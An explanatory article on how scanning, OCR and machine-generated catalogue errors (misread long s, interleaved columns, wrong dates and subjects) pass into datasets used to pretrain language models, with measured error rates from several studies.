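# How Digitisation Errors Reach Machine Learning Training Data

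## How a printed page becomes training data

Digitisation turns paper documents into computer files, usually in two steps for a book or newspaper. A scanner or camera captures an image of every page, and then optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the images into machine-readable text. Libraries adopted OCR largely to make texts searchable, but the same files are now also used to train large language models. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a text. The first and largest stage of this training, called pretraining, takes tens of billions of tokens for a small specialised model and tens of trillions for a general one. Old books suit pretraining because they are long and edited, and many are out of copyright.

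OCR misreads some characters, and the software that fills in catalogue records gets some dates and subjects wrong. These mistakes stay with the text, and whether anyone notices them depends a good deal on who handles the files at each stage and what they discard.

### From paper to text

*The American Ready Reckoner*, a book of multiplication tables for people in business, is an awkward but instructive example of this process. It belongs to the Harvard Library collection that Google began scanning in 2006.

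A letter that is blurred in the scan stays blurred unless someone scans the paper again. Newspapers often lose more detail, because many libraries photographed them onto microfilm decades ago and later scanned the film. The paper normally goes back to the shelf, but there are exceptions. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), contractors for the AI developer Anthropic cut the bindings off books it had bought, scanned the pages and discarded the originals.

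Software then straightens the page, evens out the background, often reduces greys to pure black and white, and compresses the file. These steps can erase a faint stroke or make a speck of dirt look like a full stop. The image may also be scaled down before it reaches the OCR program, which then works from a coarser picture than the one in the archive. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, processed 1,473,635 newspaper scans from Boston Public Library. They scaled each piece of a page down to at most 1.5 megapixels for Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, and to at most one megapixel for a second program, trading some accuracy for speed.

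Layout analysis is the step in OCR that finds columns, lines and blocks and puts them in reading order. Cargnelutti and colleagues used a separate model to find blocks, discarding any it detected with a confidence below 0.6. On 153 test pages, it found about 91% of the blocks that annotators had marked. A block that layout analysis misses never reaches the character recogniser, and nothing in the finished text shows that it is missing. *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) shows a different problem in the *Ready Reckoner*, where the OCR put every table cell on its own line. Even if every digit is right, the text no longer shows which price goes with which quantity.

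Next, character recognition software turns the shapes on each line into letters. Traditional programs such as Tesseract also record each word's position on the page and a confidence score for the match. Newer vision-language models, which generate text from a picture, can fill in text that the picture lacks. In one damaged advertisement from the Boston collection, Tesseract produced "Ste age Revs s may he found on", and the vision-language model produced "Storage-Rooms may be found on". The second reading was correct, but Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that filling in text this way can also cause transcription errors.

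At this point, the library or the company that did the scanning still has both the page image and the text, so the text can be checked against the page.

### Counting the errors

Two measures of OCR quality recur throughout the field. The character error rate (CER) is the number of single-character edits needed to correct a text, divided by the length of the correct text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of characters the OCR replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of characters in the correct text, including spaces. S, D and I come from the shortest set of edits that turns the OCR output into the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same fraction, calculated with words instead of characters.

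Suppose a page has "the same house" and the software returns "thc fame houfe". The correct phrase has 14 characters, of which three are wrong, so the CER is 3/14, or about 21%. All three words contain a mistake, so the WER is 3/3, or 100%. If all three wrong letters were in "house", the CER would still be 21%, but the WER would be only 33%. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a CER or a WER. Either rate can exceed 100%, because insertions also count as errors.

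Both formulas need the correct text, which somebody has to produce by looking at the page, so N and CER can't be calculated without the image. Indirect tests are a poor replacement. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) points out that benchmarks built on answering questions about a document can hide OCR flaws, because a system sometimes gets the answer right from incomplete or degraded text.

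### From the library's files to a dataset

Each volume has metadata as well as text. Metadata are data that describe an item, such as its date, author, language and subject. Cataloguers entered some of these by hand, and an algorithm produced others, which are called generated metadata.

Institutional Books 1.0, a dataset made by the Institutional Data Initiative at the Harvard Law School Library, is an example of how these parts fit together. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe how they retrieved Harvard's volumes from Google one package at a time, each containing page images, OCR text and catalogue data. They kept the full packages, extracted the text and metadata, and in June 2025 released those for the 983,004 volumes with no known copyright. The release contains 242 billion tokens in some 250 languages. They postponed releasing the images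 but offered to share them with researchers and libraries on request.

At this stage, the page images are mostly left out of what users receive. The Institutional Data Initiative's *Institutional Books 1.0* page on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site, lists the fields in the dataset, which include the text of each page and a link for each volume to HathiTrust, a digital library that holds its own copy of Harvard's scans. A user who doubts a word can follow the link and check the scan, but nobody does that for 386 million pages. The visual-elements release of *Institutional Books* (2026) adds 22.6 million pictures cut from the scans, but these are elements such as illustrations, so users can't check the printed text against them.

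The same dataset marks the two sorts of metadata with a suffix on the field name, "_src" for what came with the collection and "_gen" for what the team generated. The distinction matters most for subjects, because only 43% of the volumes that Google listed had any subject heading. Cargnelutti and colleagues therefore trained a small model to assign one of 20 broad classes, using the catalogue entry and a detected language but not the book's text. It agreed with existing labels on 978 of 1,000 test records, but the team cautions that this measures how well the model reproduces earlier classification, and that no librarian reviewed the results volume by volume. The sample record in their report, for an 1848 textbook, gives the title as "A treatise on analytical geometry of tree dimensions", with "three" misspelled in either the catalogue or the report. The suffixes are easily lost, for example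 when a developer copies out only the text and a date.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is larger and draws on more varied sources, with about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or openly licensed text. Its Open Culture section consists of books and periodicals in more than 13 languages, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. Some came as bulk releases from libraries, and about two million books came from the Internet Archive. The team built tools to detect and correct OCR errors. The correction model works from the text alone, without the page image, and can rewrite badly damaged passages instead of correcting them. Most of the corpus includes web addresses for its sources, so someone would again have to follow a link by hand to reach the page image.

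### Filters, tokens, pretraining

Before training, developers clean the text, mostly by removing leftovers of the printed page. Lowry-Duda and colleagues, who reworked Institutional Books in 2026, removed nearly two million duplicate page scans, including 560 of the 692 scans in a *Memoir of Isaac Richardson*. They also removed 2.3 billion hyphens at line ends, 273 million running heads and feet, and 434 million page numbers. They removed the page boundaries from the main text, so a sentence there no longer has a page number to look up. They did not run OCR again or try to correct individual misreadings. They found a library notice about "a fine of five cents a day" 21,056 times, and a near-identical version another 19,072 times, because Google had scanned the books' back covers too.

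Cleaning can also damage text, as it did with the *Ready Reckoner*. The rule for removing page numbers deletes any line that consists of a short number if it is among the first five or last five lines of a page. The OCR put each table cell in this book on its own line, so nearly all of those ten lines were short numbers. The rule deleted an average of 8.7 lines per page, the highest rate in the collection. The original release still has the unaltered OCR text, but a developer who uses the cleaned version gets a multiplication table with numbers missing.

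Quality filters usually test whether a passage resembles ordinary language. Lowry-Duda and colleagues used a small language model to score nearly all of their 1.4 billion paragraphs by how hard they were to predict. The worst scores went mostly to garbled OCR, as one would hope, but the best went to the words "General Electric Company." repeated down a column of a patent index. The score measures predictability and is not checked against the printed page, so a paragraph with "fame" in place of "same" would presumably pass easily.

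Tokenisation then splits the text into units from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number. Common words usually get their own token, but a misspelling such as "houfe" often breaks into several, so the number of tokens per word is a rough indicator of bad OCR. Cargnelutti and colleagues scored how close each text came to 1.25 tokens per word, and the English volumes with very low scores were mainly tables, graphs and sheet music.

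Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used a collection of this kind to train TypewriterLM, a historical language model, which learns only from text published before a chosen date. They rejoined split words, removed fragments with too many capitals or symbols, and deleted ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library". They then built a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from the cleaned text and trained the model on about 140 billion tokens, or some two and a half passes through a corpus of 54 billion. Pretraining treats the next token in the file as the right answer, so if the file has "houfe", the training procedure rewards the model for predicting "houfe".

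### Who trains on scanned books

Institutional Books supplied 97.7% of the tokens in TypewriterLM's corpus. Lowry-Duda and colleagues name two other models that use Institutional Books. The first, talkie-1930, is a historical model with 13 billion parameters and a training corpus of 260 billion tokens. The second, K2-V2, is a general reasoning model whose developers used the books as long documents in mid-training, a phase that follows most of pretraining. Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus. In *Food for AI thought and the library initiative improving AI's digital diet*, Harvard Law School reported more than 45,000 downloads of Institutional Books, though a download doesn't necessarily lead to a trained model.

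Commercial developers seldom publish such details, so the court record in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is useful. Three authors had sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for copying their books. The order of June 2025 records that the company spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. It scanned each book into a PDF file with page images and machine-readable text, and made its own catalogue of them. Engineers then chose subsets for training, including two different subsets of the printed books for two different models. Staff or software removed headers, footers and page numbers, and the cleaned copies were converted into tokens. The court held that the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use under US copyright law, but denied that protection to a library of pirated copies. The order is good evidence that a leading developer trains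 on scanned print, but weaker evidence of how much, because Anthropic resisted putting on record which copies it had used and took back a spreadsheet of its data mixes.

### What makes an error silent

*Historical Newspapers Dataset Released*, Digital Commonwealth's announcement of Boston Public Library's newspaper data, shows two OCR versions of a 1910 funeral notice. The older version places the service at the home of "Mrs. Clifford a eyo", and the newer one at the home of "Mrs. Clifford Prevost". The older reading is obviously wrong. "Prevost" is very probably right, but if the software had produced "Prescott" instead, the line would read just as smoothly, and only a check against the printed page would reveal the mistake. An error like this, which reads as correct text and so goes unnoticed by readers and quality filters, is a fluent error.

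Plain text exports usually omit the OCR program's confidence in each word, so a guess looks the same as a certainty. Institutional Books does include an OCR score from Google, but it is a single number from 0 to 100 for a whole volume, so it cannot identify a bad page in a good book. Cargnelutti and colleagues compared it with a second automatic score. The averages were close, at 88.38 and 88.16, but the two scores differed by about ten points for books from the 18th and 20th centuries, and the team could not fully explain why. They acknowledge that the scores are hard to check without the scans.

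The division of labour makes the problem worse. Google scanned the *Ready Reckoner*, Harvard catalogued it, and the Institutional Data Initiative packaged it for developers who had no part in that work and may never open the book. Readers of digitised collections used to have the scan close at hand. Cargnelutti and colleagues note that the text of many newspaper collections is so poor that it serves mainly for loose keyword searches, which lead people to the scans they then read. Bad OCR could make these readers miss a search result, but a model in training gets only the text, errors included.

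All of this is avoidable. The Boston dataset includes the position of every block on its page and the output of both OCR programs, so a user can at least find the places where the two disagree. Anthropic kept its page images with the text, and its engineers could open any book. According to the court, they did so to judge which books would be good to train on.

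## Errors in scanned text: causes and measured rates

An OCR program can only work from the image it receives, which is sometimes poor or even wrong. Eighteenth Century Collections Online (ECCO) is a well-studied example of poor images. Sold by the publisher Gale, it contains more than 200,000 works from 18th-century Britain, most of them in English. Gale's OCR program read two-tone scans of microfilm, in which faint strokes easily disappear. Liimatta, in *OCR quality and the resilience of algorithmic identification of linguistic register features*, gives these scans as a main reason for the often low quality of the text, along with an OCR program that had no training on 18th-century type.

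Worse, compression can replace one clear character with another. In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox copier. On the copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as only 14. Kriesel's account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, also shows a cost table in which 65 had become 85, an error noticed only because the figures in such tables normally run in ascending order. Kriesel had switched OCR off, so text recognition did not cause the errors.

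The errors came from the way the copier compressed scans. Its software cut the page image into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. If a 6 was grouped with 8s, the scan could show a sharp 8 in its place. The file format, JBIG2, also allows a lossless version, which stores the small differences between each patch and its replacement, but Kriesel concluded that Xerox's software had left that step out.

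Xerox at first recommended a higher quality setting, but Kriesel reproduced the fault on that setting too. On 12 August the company confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect every compression mode, on hundreds of thousands of machines, and it released patches later that month. Kriesel's examples are office documents, so they give no error rate for library books. They show that comparing a text with its page image is not always enough, because the wrong digit may be in the image itself and can then be detected only by checking the paper original.

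### Columns read straight across

Layout analysis is the next source of errors. If one newspaper column begins "The mayor opened / the new bridge" and the column beside it begins "Wheat prices fell / again on Monday", software that misses the gap between them returns "The mayor opened Wheat prices fell the new bridge again on Monday". A spellchecker won't catch this because every word is spelled correctly. This kind of error is also the usual explanation for the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

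Newspapers are especially prone to errors because a single page can hold many separate items. *Chronicling Germany* (2024), a dataset of historical German newspapers, includes pages with several columns, further horizontal divisions and up to 500 elements to mark. Newspaper portals often lack reliable layout information for such pages, so the lines of text are jumbled.

The main public collection of US newspaper scans is the Library of Congress's Chronicling America, which has about 20 million. Its text is divided into pages but not articles. In *American Stories*, Dell, Carlson and colleagues (2023) found that headlines, articles, captions and advertisements often ran together, and judged the text too poor for training a language model to understand historical English. Langlais and colleagues still used it in Common Corpus, after some filtering and post-processing. Their subset of US newspapers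 contains 199.3 billion tokens, about a tenth of the corpus.

Dell and colleagues built a system that finds the regions of a page before it recognises the text. On ten full pages that students had transcribed by hand, its CER was 5.1%. When they supplied the correct regions and lines, leaving only character recognition to cause errors, the CER was 4.3%. Layout errors therefore added about 0.8 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the system was trained on 2,202 labelled newspaper pages, and the Library of Congress's own text was produced without a comparable layout step.

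### The long s and the female sign

Printers in the 18th century used two forms of the lowercase s. The long s (ſ) appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a word and looks much like an f, so an OCR program that wasn't trained on it tends to read it as an f, turning "house" into "houfe" and "same" into "fame".

Hill and Hengchen (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis*, compared the OCR text of 2,231 ECCO documents with versions typed by hand for the Text Creation Partnership. Of all the letters, only s made a word significantly less likely to be recognised correctly, although some joined letters, such as ct and ff, also caused errors. Words containing f made up 11% of the distinct words in the typed text and 33.7% in the OCR text. The researchers also listed the 500 most frequent words in each version, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and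 a fifth of the entries did not match. The mismatches include both words in each of the pairs "fame" and "same", "foul" and "soul", "fight" and "sight", and "loft" and "lost".

OCR programs also have trouble with symbols that are not letters. Zoologists record the sex of specimens with the male and female symbols, which are often garbled in the OCR text of the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a digital collection of natural history literature. *What new OCR tools can offer BHL* (2026), a post on the library's forum, gives an example from a list of shrimp specimens. The printed page has two males, three females and one egg-carrying female, but the OCR text has "2 36, 3 22, 1 ovigerous 2". A zoologist could work out the error from the six body lengths that follow, one for each animal, but a program that collects specimen counts probably could not. Several newer tools recovered the symbols, though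 not all did so perfectly.

### Scattered and systematic errors

In that line, all three female signs became a 2, while the two male signs became a 3 and a 6. One line is too little to show how either sign was read across the whole library. The misreading of the female sign is an example of a systematic error, which takes the same wrong form each time its cause recurs. A scattered error takes many different wrong forms, none of them frequent. The Xerox fault could produce both patterns. One of Kriesel's copiers made the same substitutions on every scan of the construction plan, and another gave different wrong numbers each time.

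ECCO contains many systematic and many scattered errors. Misreadings of the long s are largely systematic. When Hill and Hengchen searched for words that appeared in similar contexts to "north", their software almost always returned "weft" instead of "west". Scattered errors inflate the vocabulary. The OCR text has 2.7 million distinct forms, against 765,000 in the typed version of the same pages, and most of the extra forms are presumably garbled words that occur only a few times. Some words are affected by both kinds of error, so "passion" also appears as "paflion" and "pafion".

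Errors are also harder to detect when the wrong form is itself a word. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) sorts errors by checking them against a lexicon drawn from 18th-century sources. By this test, "houfe" is a non-word error, which software can detect fairly easily. "Weft" is a real-word error, since weavers used the term, and a reader might well miss it. Both are systematic errors caused by the long s, so regularity alone does not make an error easy to find.

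Random dirt can produce real words too. Liimatta (2023), in *Effect of data quality on the automated identification of register features*, counted grammatical features in both versions of ECCO. As OCR quality fell, the text contained more stray capital I's, which the software counted as the pronoun "I".

### ECCO against a typed copy

Hill and Hengchen also used the typed copy to estimate how much of ECCO's text is wrong. On the average page, 74.4% of the words in the OCR text matched words on the typed page, so about one OCR word in four was an error. The OCR text contained 81.4% of the words on the typed page. The OCR was too messy to line up word by word, so the researchers compared how often each word occurred on a page, regardless of order. This method would not detect errors in word order, such as two interleaved columns.

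The two versions are much closer in total characters, differing by 114,342 out of 328 million, or about 0.03%, when punctuation and numbers are excluded. But misreading an s as an f doesn't change the total, so a text can have almost exactly the right number of letters even when a quarter of its words are wrong.

The OCR program gave each page a confidence score. Hill and Hengchen found that these scores rose and fell with measured accuracy but overstated it. Liimatta averaged the same scores over each work and found that below roughly 75% to 80%, the word and character counts of the OCR text no longer had a consistent relation to those of the typed text.

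### Scores without a correct text

Typed copies are rare, and Cargnelutti and colleagues had none for Harvard's Institutional Books. They relied instead on Google's score and a second score, which they calculated with *OCRoscope*, a small program from Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus.

OCRoscope scores OCR quality using language detection, which can identify the language of a long text even when many words are garbled but often fails on a short, garbled fragment. It first identifies the language of the whole document, then slides a seven-word window along the text and identifies the language of each window. The score is the share of windows whose language matches that of the whole document. Pleias chose the language detector cld2, which is not the most accurate available, because it is fast and makes more mistakes on noisy text than better detectors do. Those extra mistakes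 make it easier to tell good OCR from merely acceptable OCR.

The developers illustrate this with a French newspaper report from January 1793. The detector identified the full passage as French with more than 99% confidence, despite fragments such as "n k M p v riote Thorild". But 41% of the seven-word windows failed, so the score was 59%. The French National Library's estimate was 85%, but that figure covers the whole document and counts valid words. The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, so we cannot tell from them which is more accurate. They do show how much a quality score depends on who calculates it. Pleias also warns that the scores OCR programs give themselves vary between programs, and even between versions of one program. Liimatta's threshold of 75% to 80% for ECCO therefore cannot simply be applied to Harvard's average of 88.

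An OCRoscope average of 88.16 means that about 12% of the windows in a typical volume did not register as the volume's language. This is not an error rate, because a single garbled word falls into as many as seven overlapping windows and may spoil all of them or none. The two Harvard averages agree closely, but OCRoscope's scores varied more from volume to volume, with a standard deviation of 16.16 against 12.31 for Google's. The two scores differ by ten points for 18th-century books and by a similar amount for 20th-century books. The long s might explain some of the 18th-century gap, since the two methods may respond to it differently, but printers had abandoned it long before the 20th century.

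Cargnelutti and colleagues inspected random samples by hand and concluded that most of the collection has limited OCR damage, with clear outliers. However, they also trained a small model to label each line of text by type, and it classed 2.4 billion of 18.4 billion lines (13%) as noise or broken text. This figure is very rough because the model labelled only 71% of its test lines correctly. Some of the lines it flagged may also come from tables and maps that the OCR read correctly.

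PleIAs' *OCRerrcr* is a language model with 400 million parameters that marks individual words containing OCR errors. It was trained on about 1,000 documents in which people had marked the errors. In the sentence "They did not approach cer, but turned away and passed irom her presence", it marks "cer" and "irom". Counting the marks gives an estimated error rate. PleIAs considers it more accurate than OCRoscope, particularly on documents with few mistakes, but it takes much more computing, which makes it harder to use on a very large corpus.

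Scores of this kind have trouble with fluent errors. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on Tamil, whose developers wrote a "garble score" for scanned books. They read 20 documents that the score had flagged and 20 that it had not, and found that it had wrongly flagged some documents and missed others. They also acknowledge that none of their rules can detect an error that turns one valid Tamil word into another. Hill and Hengchen tried to identify garbled text in ECCO by its unusually varied vocabulary, but three standard measures of variety all failed to separate bad OCR from clean text.

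### Twenty passages of Polish

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) combines an automatic count over a whole corpus with a close reading of a few passages. Kocur assembled about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, in 294,369 documents, and trained small historical language models on them. Most of the documents are newspaper and magazine issues, and nearly all the text is OCR from the Internet Archive. Less than 1% comes from Wolne Lektury, an online library of transcribed literature, which Kocur used as a control because it has no OCR errors.

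A program went through every word and flagged four kinds of oddity:

- a stray symbol inside a word
- a digit attached to a letter
- a capital letter after a small one
- a word of four or more letters with no vowel

The program flagged 56.9 million words of the scanned text, or 1.83%. It flagged 0.26% of words in the transcribed text, which Kocur treats as the rate of false alarms. The difference, 1.57%, is the estimated rate of real corruption. Stray symbols were by far the most common problem. The program flagged 1.59% of words in the median scanned document and 20.89% in the worst.

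These figures have weaknesses. The false-alarm rate is an average over very uneven documents. The median transcribed document had no flagged words, while one had 77.19%. The four tests catch only words that look wrong, so they would miss an error like the one in an encyclopedia where the OCR turned the year 1289 into 1989. Kocur had also cleaned the text before counting, by dropping lines of four or more words if fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. This removed about a tenth of all lines, which contained 52% of all digits. The 1.83% figure therefore excludes many of the worst lines, as well as many tables and price lists.

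For the close reading, Kocur drew 20 random passages of about 400 characters from 12 of the scanned documents and corrected them by hand, keeping period spellings. Eleven passages were in good condition. They needed 30 edits over 4,434 characters, a character error rate (CER) of 0.68%. Their word error rate was 4.71%, partly because five words had split or run together, each of which counts as two word edits. Two passages had no errors, and the worst had a CER of 2.22%.

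The other nine passages, 45% of the sample, could not be corrected because the context did not show what the printed page had contained. In these, two columns alternate line by line, a fragment of a neighbouring article appears in the text, or a clause breaks off mid-word and the next begins somewhere else.

A CER of 0.68% would normally count as excellent, but it applies only to passages that still read as continuous prose, which excludes interleaved columns. The count of suspicious words also misses interleaved columns, since every word in them may be spelled correctly. Dropping every document with more than 5% suspicious words would remove 2.1% of the scanned text but could easily leave the interleaved columns in the rest.

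Kocur acknowledges the sample's limits. A single annotator made all the corrections without page images, so the "correct" text is a reconstruction from context. If the annotator missed any fluent errors, the true CER is higher than 0.68%. The 12 documents also came from an early stage of the collection, before the last 78,000 or so documents had arrived.

The sample is also very small, at twenty passages. Even if they were independent draws, the share of uncorrectable text could plausibly lie between about 26% and 66%, and the uncertainty is wider than that because some passages come from the same document. The sample is good evidence that layout collapse is common in this corpus, but it can't give a precise rate. Books with a single column per page should do better than newspapers. Kocur published the passages and the identifiers of their source documents, so anyone who obtains the scans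 can check the corrections.

### Languages and scripts

Most of the detailed measurements are for English, and OCR generally does worse on other languages. Dell and colleagues left out foreign-language newspapers because standard OCR programs tend to perform poorly on them. German poses a specific problem because many older documents are printed in blackletter, an angular type. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* reports that printers used blackletter for 80% of German documents between 1800 and 1941, and that modern systems with no special training on it have a CER of 50% to 70%. German books and newspapers make up about 76 billion tokens of Common Corpus, so each library's choice of OCR program matters a good deal.

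Error rates for the same language can also differ by script. *KazakhOCR* (2026) tested Tesseract on Kazakh in Cyrillic, Latin and Arabic scripts, using 200 computer-generated images for each. The CER was 4.3% for Cyrillic, 11.4% for Latin and 15.0% for Arabic. The WER, however, was highest for Latin, at 51.6%, compared with 47.5% for Arabic and 30.3% for Cyrillic.

The broadest comparison, *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 recent OCR systems on images generated from real sentences in 158 scripts. Each sentence had a clean image and one that imitated an aged document. A transcription passed if its CER was 5% or less. For the Latin script, the best system passed 95.3% of the time and every system passed more than 75% of the time. For nine other widely used scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari, the highest average pass rate of any system was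 82.7%. For the remaining 148 scripts it was 7.7%, and eight of the 14 systems scored below 1%. These 148 include Khmer, Sinhala and Ethiopic, which tens of millions of people use. Given an unfamiliar script, the systems often produced fluent-looking text in a related one, such as Devanagari for Gujarati. These results probably overstate accuracy on real scans, because computer-generated images lack some of the difficulties of real ones.

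Even within the Latin alphabet, the errors can fall mainly on one part of the writing. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) studied archival documents in Lakota, a Native American language. It reports a CER for the whole text and separate rates for the base letters and for the diacritics, the marks added to them. Four of the systems, without any training on Lakota, gave these results:

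| OCR system | CER, all text | Base letters | Diacritics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transkribus (Text Titan II) | 15.73% | 5.79% | 61.20% |
| GLM-OCR | 17.09% | 2.75% | 85.28% |
| Qwen3-VL (2B) | 18.06% | 4.47% | 85.06% |
| Tesseract v5 | 32.58% | 28.14% | 84.93% |

Of these, GLM-OCR was the best at base letters and the worst at diacritics. In common Lakota spellings, diacritics distinguish one consonant from another, so a text without them can look clean to someone who doesn't read Lakota even though many of its words are wrong.

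The automatic quality scores also don't cover many of the languages where they would help most. OCRoscope covers about 80 languages, while Institutional Books contains about 250, and OCRerrcr covers English, French and German.

### What a low average can hide

Suppose two books have 100 pages each. In the first, every page has a character error rate (CER) of 3.5%. In the second, 95 pages have a CER of 0.5%, and the other five, which contain complicated tables, have a CER of 60%. Both books average about 3.5%, but the first is readable throughout, while the second has five unreadable pages.

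OCR accuracy can vary widely within a collection. In Hill and Hengchen's study, the share of correct words in the OCR text of a work ranged from 11% to 93%. Within a single work, the gap between the best and worst pages averaged 54 percentage points.

Average error rates exclude some of the worst material because it is never transcribed. Dell and colleagues trained a classifier to label each region of a newspaper page by legibility. Out of 438 million article regions, it labelled 26 million as illegible and another 77 million as borderline. Their system does not transcribe the illegible regions. The share of illegible articles varied with place and period, so a corpus built this way could have a fairly low character error rate and still contain very little text from some towns or decades.

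The CER also gives every character the same weight. Dell and colleagues found that confusion between commas and full stops was especially common in their output. Each such mistake counts as one edit, the same as turning 65 into 85 in a cost table.

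## Errors in machine-made catalogue data

A misread digit in a book's text usually damages one price or page number, but one in its catalogue record can date the whole book to the wrong century. The best documented case is Google Books, Google's searchable collection of scanned books. Geoffrey Nunberg, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined its records in *Google Books*, a 2009 post on the blog Language Log. He wanted to find out, for example, when "the United States is" began to replace "the United States are", which a search can show only if the dates are right.

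Nunberg searched for famous people in books that Google dated to before they were born. The search for Charles Dickens returned 182 results, more than 80% of which were misdated books that mentioned the novelist, and the search for Barack Obama returned 29. Nunberg also searched for "candy bar" in books from before 1920. Google listed 66, and 46 of those (70%) had the wrong date.

That 70% is a poor guide to the whole collection, because a search for a modern phrase in old books mostly finds misdated ones. Suppose Google dates 10,000 books to before 1920 and 200 of them (2%) are really modern. If "candy bar" appears in 5% of the modern books and 0.05% of the old ones, the search finds ten modern books and about five old ones. About two-thirds of the hits are misdated, although only 2% of the records are wrong. Nunberg also doubted that the 70% would hold in general, but noted that even a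 5% error rate would mean hundreds of thousands of wrong dates.

### Years printed in the wrong place

Some of the wrong years were printed in the books themselves. Google dated *London of To-day*, an 1890 guidebook, to 1774, the year a shirtmaker who advertised in its opening pages had set up in business. It dated a 1901 book about English bookplates to 1574, the year on a bookplate reproduced at the front. It dated a 1919 edition of *Robinson Crusoe* to 1719 because the title page mentioned the author's edition of that year.

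Nunberg concluded that Google's software was picking dates out of the OCR text. This was a reasonable guess, because OCR doesn't distinguish a publication date such as "Boston, 1890" from another date such as "Established 1774", and a program that looks for a four-digit number near the front of a book can easily choose the wrong one. Dan Clancy, Google's chief engineer for the project, had blamed the libraries for the wrong dates, so Nunberg looked up ten misdated books from one search in the catalogues of the libraries that had supplied them. All ten were dated correctly there.

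Jon Orwant, who managed Google's metadata team, denied in the comments that Google extracted publication dates from OCR. He said that people had made all of these errors, some at Google but most elsewhere, and that someone at Google had probably entered any date taken from a book's opening pages. Nunberg accepted that some of his guesses had been wrong, and joked: "do something dumb enough, and it's hard to tell you from a machine." But he still wanted to know why Google would pay somebody to date a book that Harvard had already dated correctly. Orwant had mentioned a contract that stopped Google from displaying raw library records, but Nunberg found this explanation incomplete.

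Orwant's denial deserves more weight than Nunberg's inference, because Orwant knew the system from the inside and Nunberg was working backwards from its output. The most quoted examples of bad automatic dating are therefore probably human errors. Still, both agreed that the wrong years came from the books' own pages, and a program that reads those pages has to deal with the same advertisements and bookplates.

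### The books of 1899

Google's records also dated unusually many books to 1899, including Stephen King's 1983 novel *Christine*. Orwant explained that a Brazilian supplier of catalogue data had used 1899 as a placeholder for missing dates. As a result, Google had listed 250,000 books under the wrong year. A supplier in New Jersey had used 1905 in the same way.

Nunberg replied that only one of the 1899 books he had cited was in Portuguese, and that huge numbers of books had other wrong dates. Orwant answered that the Brazilian supplier sent records for books in every language. His own examples support Nunberg's second point. A Google employee had mistyped the date of Tom Wolfe's *The Bonfire of the Vanities* as 1888 instead of 1988, and a French catalogue had supplied 1848 for a Henry James novel from 1897.

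Nobody in the discussion knew why the supplier had chosen 1899. One reader, Seth Finkelstein, suggested that the date came from software that counts years from 1900 and uses −1 for "unknown", which would give 1899.

Google had dozens of records with the correct date for *Christine*, so it could have rejected the wrong date by majority. Orwant said that Google deliberately kept such outliers, because a very old book sometimes has the same title as a modern one and a simple common-sense check would hide the old one. Google would instead ignore the 1899 dates from this one supplier.

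A placeholder date is a systematic error, so it is easy to spot across many records as a spike in one year, but it can be almost impossible to notice in a single record. *Christine* obviously does not belong in 1899, but a Brazilian novel from 1910 with the same wrong date would look normal.

### Moby Dick under "Computers"

Nunberg found equally strange subject categories. Google had filed an edition of *Moby Dick* under "Computers", a French edition of *Hamlet* under "Antiques and Collectibles", and a biography of Mae West, subtitled *Icon in Black and White*, under "Religion". The categories came from BISAC, a scheme booksellers use to decide where to shelve books. BISAC was only about 20 years old, so Nunberg reasoned that libraries could not have assigned its categories to older books and that Google's software must have done so.

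Nunberg was partly right that Google's software had misclassified the books. Orwant said that when a book had no BISAC subject category, Google tried to guess one and was correct about 90% of the time. One wrong guess put the *Century Dictionary* of 1891 under "Family & Relationships", because the library had given it the heading "Names/US" and Google's system matched that to the category for baby names. However, "Computers" for *Moby Dick* came from a commercial supplier in Korea, and "Religion" for a book about Mae West came from one in North Carolina. Nunberg had thought the Mae West error was typical of a statistical classifier misled by the word "icon". A classifier may have made that error, but it was probably not Google's.

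Some records belonged to another book. The entry for an 1818 work on cosmology led to a novel by Barbara Taylor Bradford because of a barcode mistake at Google. In another case, Google had scanned two books in succession without marking where the second began. Errors like these affect the author, title, date and subject together, though each field may be correct for some other book.

### How many records are wrong

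Orwant estimated that the system, which combined more than a trillion pieces of metadata from over a hundred sources, contained millions of errors. He invited critics to devise their own measure of quality and track it over time. James and Weiss came closest in *An Assessment of Google Books' Metadata* (2012). They checked the author, title, publisher and year in 400 randomly selected records and found errors in 36% of them, a higher rate than they would expect in a typical library catalogue.

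With a sample of 400, the true figure probably lay between about 31% and 41%. The records were a random sample, so this is much better evidence than the candy bars. But 36% is the share of records with an error in at least one of the four fields, so the share with a wrong date could be much lower.

Later evidence comes from individual cases, which show that errors persisted but not how common they were. In December 2011, Nunberg told Times Higher Education that Google's corrections were "a drop in a greatly enlarged ocean". The article, Reisz's *Do you feel lucky?* (2011), also reports that Google often dated periodicals by their first issue. In *More Metadata Muddles on Google Books* (Language Log, 2014), Nunberg listed more records attached to the wrong books, including an entry for *Tudor Historical Thought* that opened a book about tattoos. By the time readers commented, that entry seemed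 to work properly.

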